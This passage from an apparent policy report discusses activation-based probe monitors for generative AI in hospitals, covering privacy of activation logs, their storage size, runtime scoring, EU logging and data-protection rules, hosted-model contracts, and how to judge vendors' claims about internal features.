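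Deleting a patient's name from an activation log's label does not make the log anonymous if the name also appears in the message, because it may be possible to reconstruct the message from the activations. Storing only selected features makes reconstruction harder, but those features can still reveal sensitive information, such as clues to a patient's race. Hospitals should protect activation logs as carefully as the clinical notes.

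Full logs are also very large. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces about 262 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and Washington University receive about 5 million messages a year. If each message has 200 tokens, full logs for that many messages would take up roughly 260 terabytes a year, and logs of a single layer would take up about 8 terabytes.

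A monitor can avoid most of this by calculating its score during the run and then discarding the activations. The log needs only the score, the threshold, and the model and probe versions. If an auditor later wants to examine a case, the hospital can run the stored message through the same model again, but only if the hospital or vendor has kept that version and uses the same numerical settings. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but not to save every activation.

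With a hosted model, the developer computes the activations on its own computers, so the hospital's contract should specify what data the developer stores, how long it keeps the data, and whether it can use the data for training.

Audits for racial bias need data on patients' race, which EU law specially protects. The Omnibus gives hospitals the legal basis that developers already had for using such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Hospitals face the same limits as developers, including a ban on giving other parties access to the data. A hospital relying on this legal basis might therefore have to run an outside auditor's tests itself and share only the results.

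### Claims about deployed products

MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI for a regulated purpose. If so, no FDA-cleared device yet monitors the activations of a generative model used for such a purpose. A vendor could still monitor activations in a product the FDA doesn't oversee, such as some tools that draft messages, or in a device that only predicts risk.

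A company's statement that its product uses internal features does not show that the features improve care. To support the claim, the company should say whether the features affect live cases or only help its engineers find faults. If the features are used in a monitor, the company should also publish results from tests at outside hospitals.
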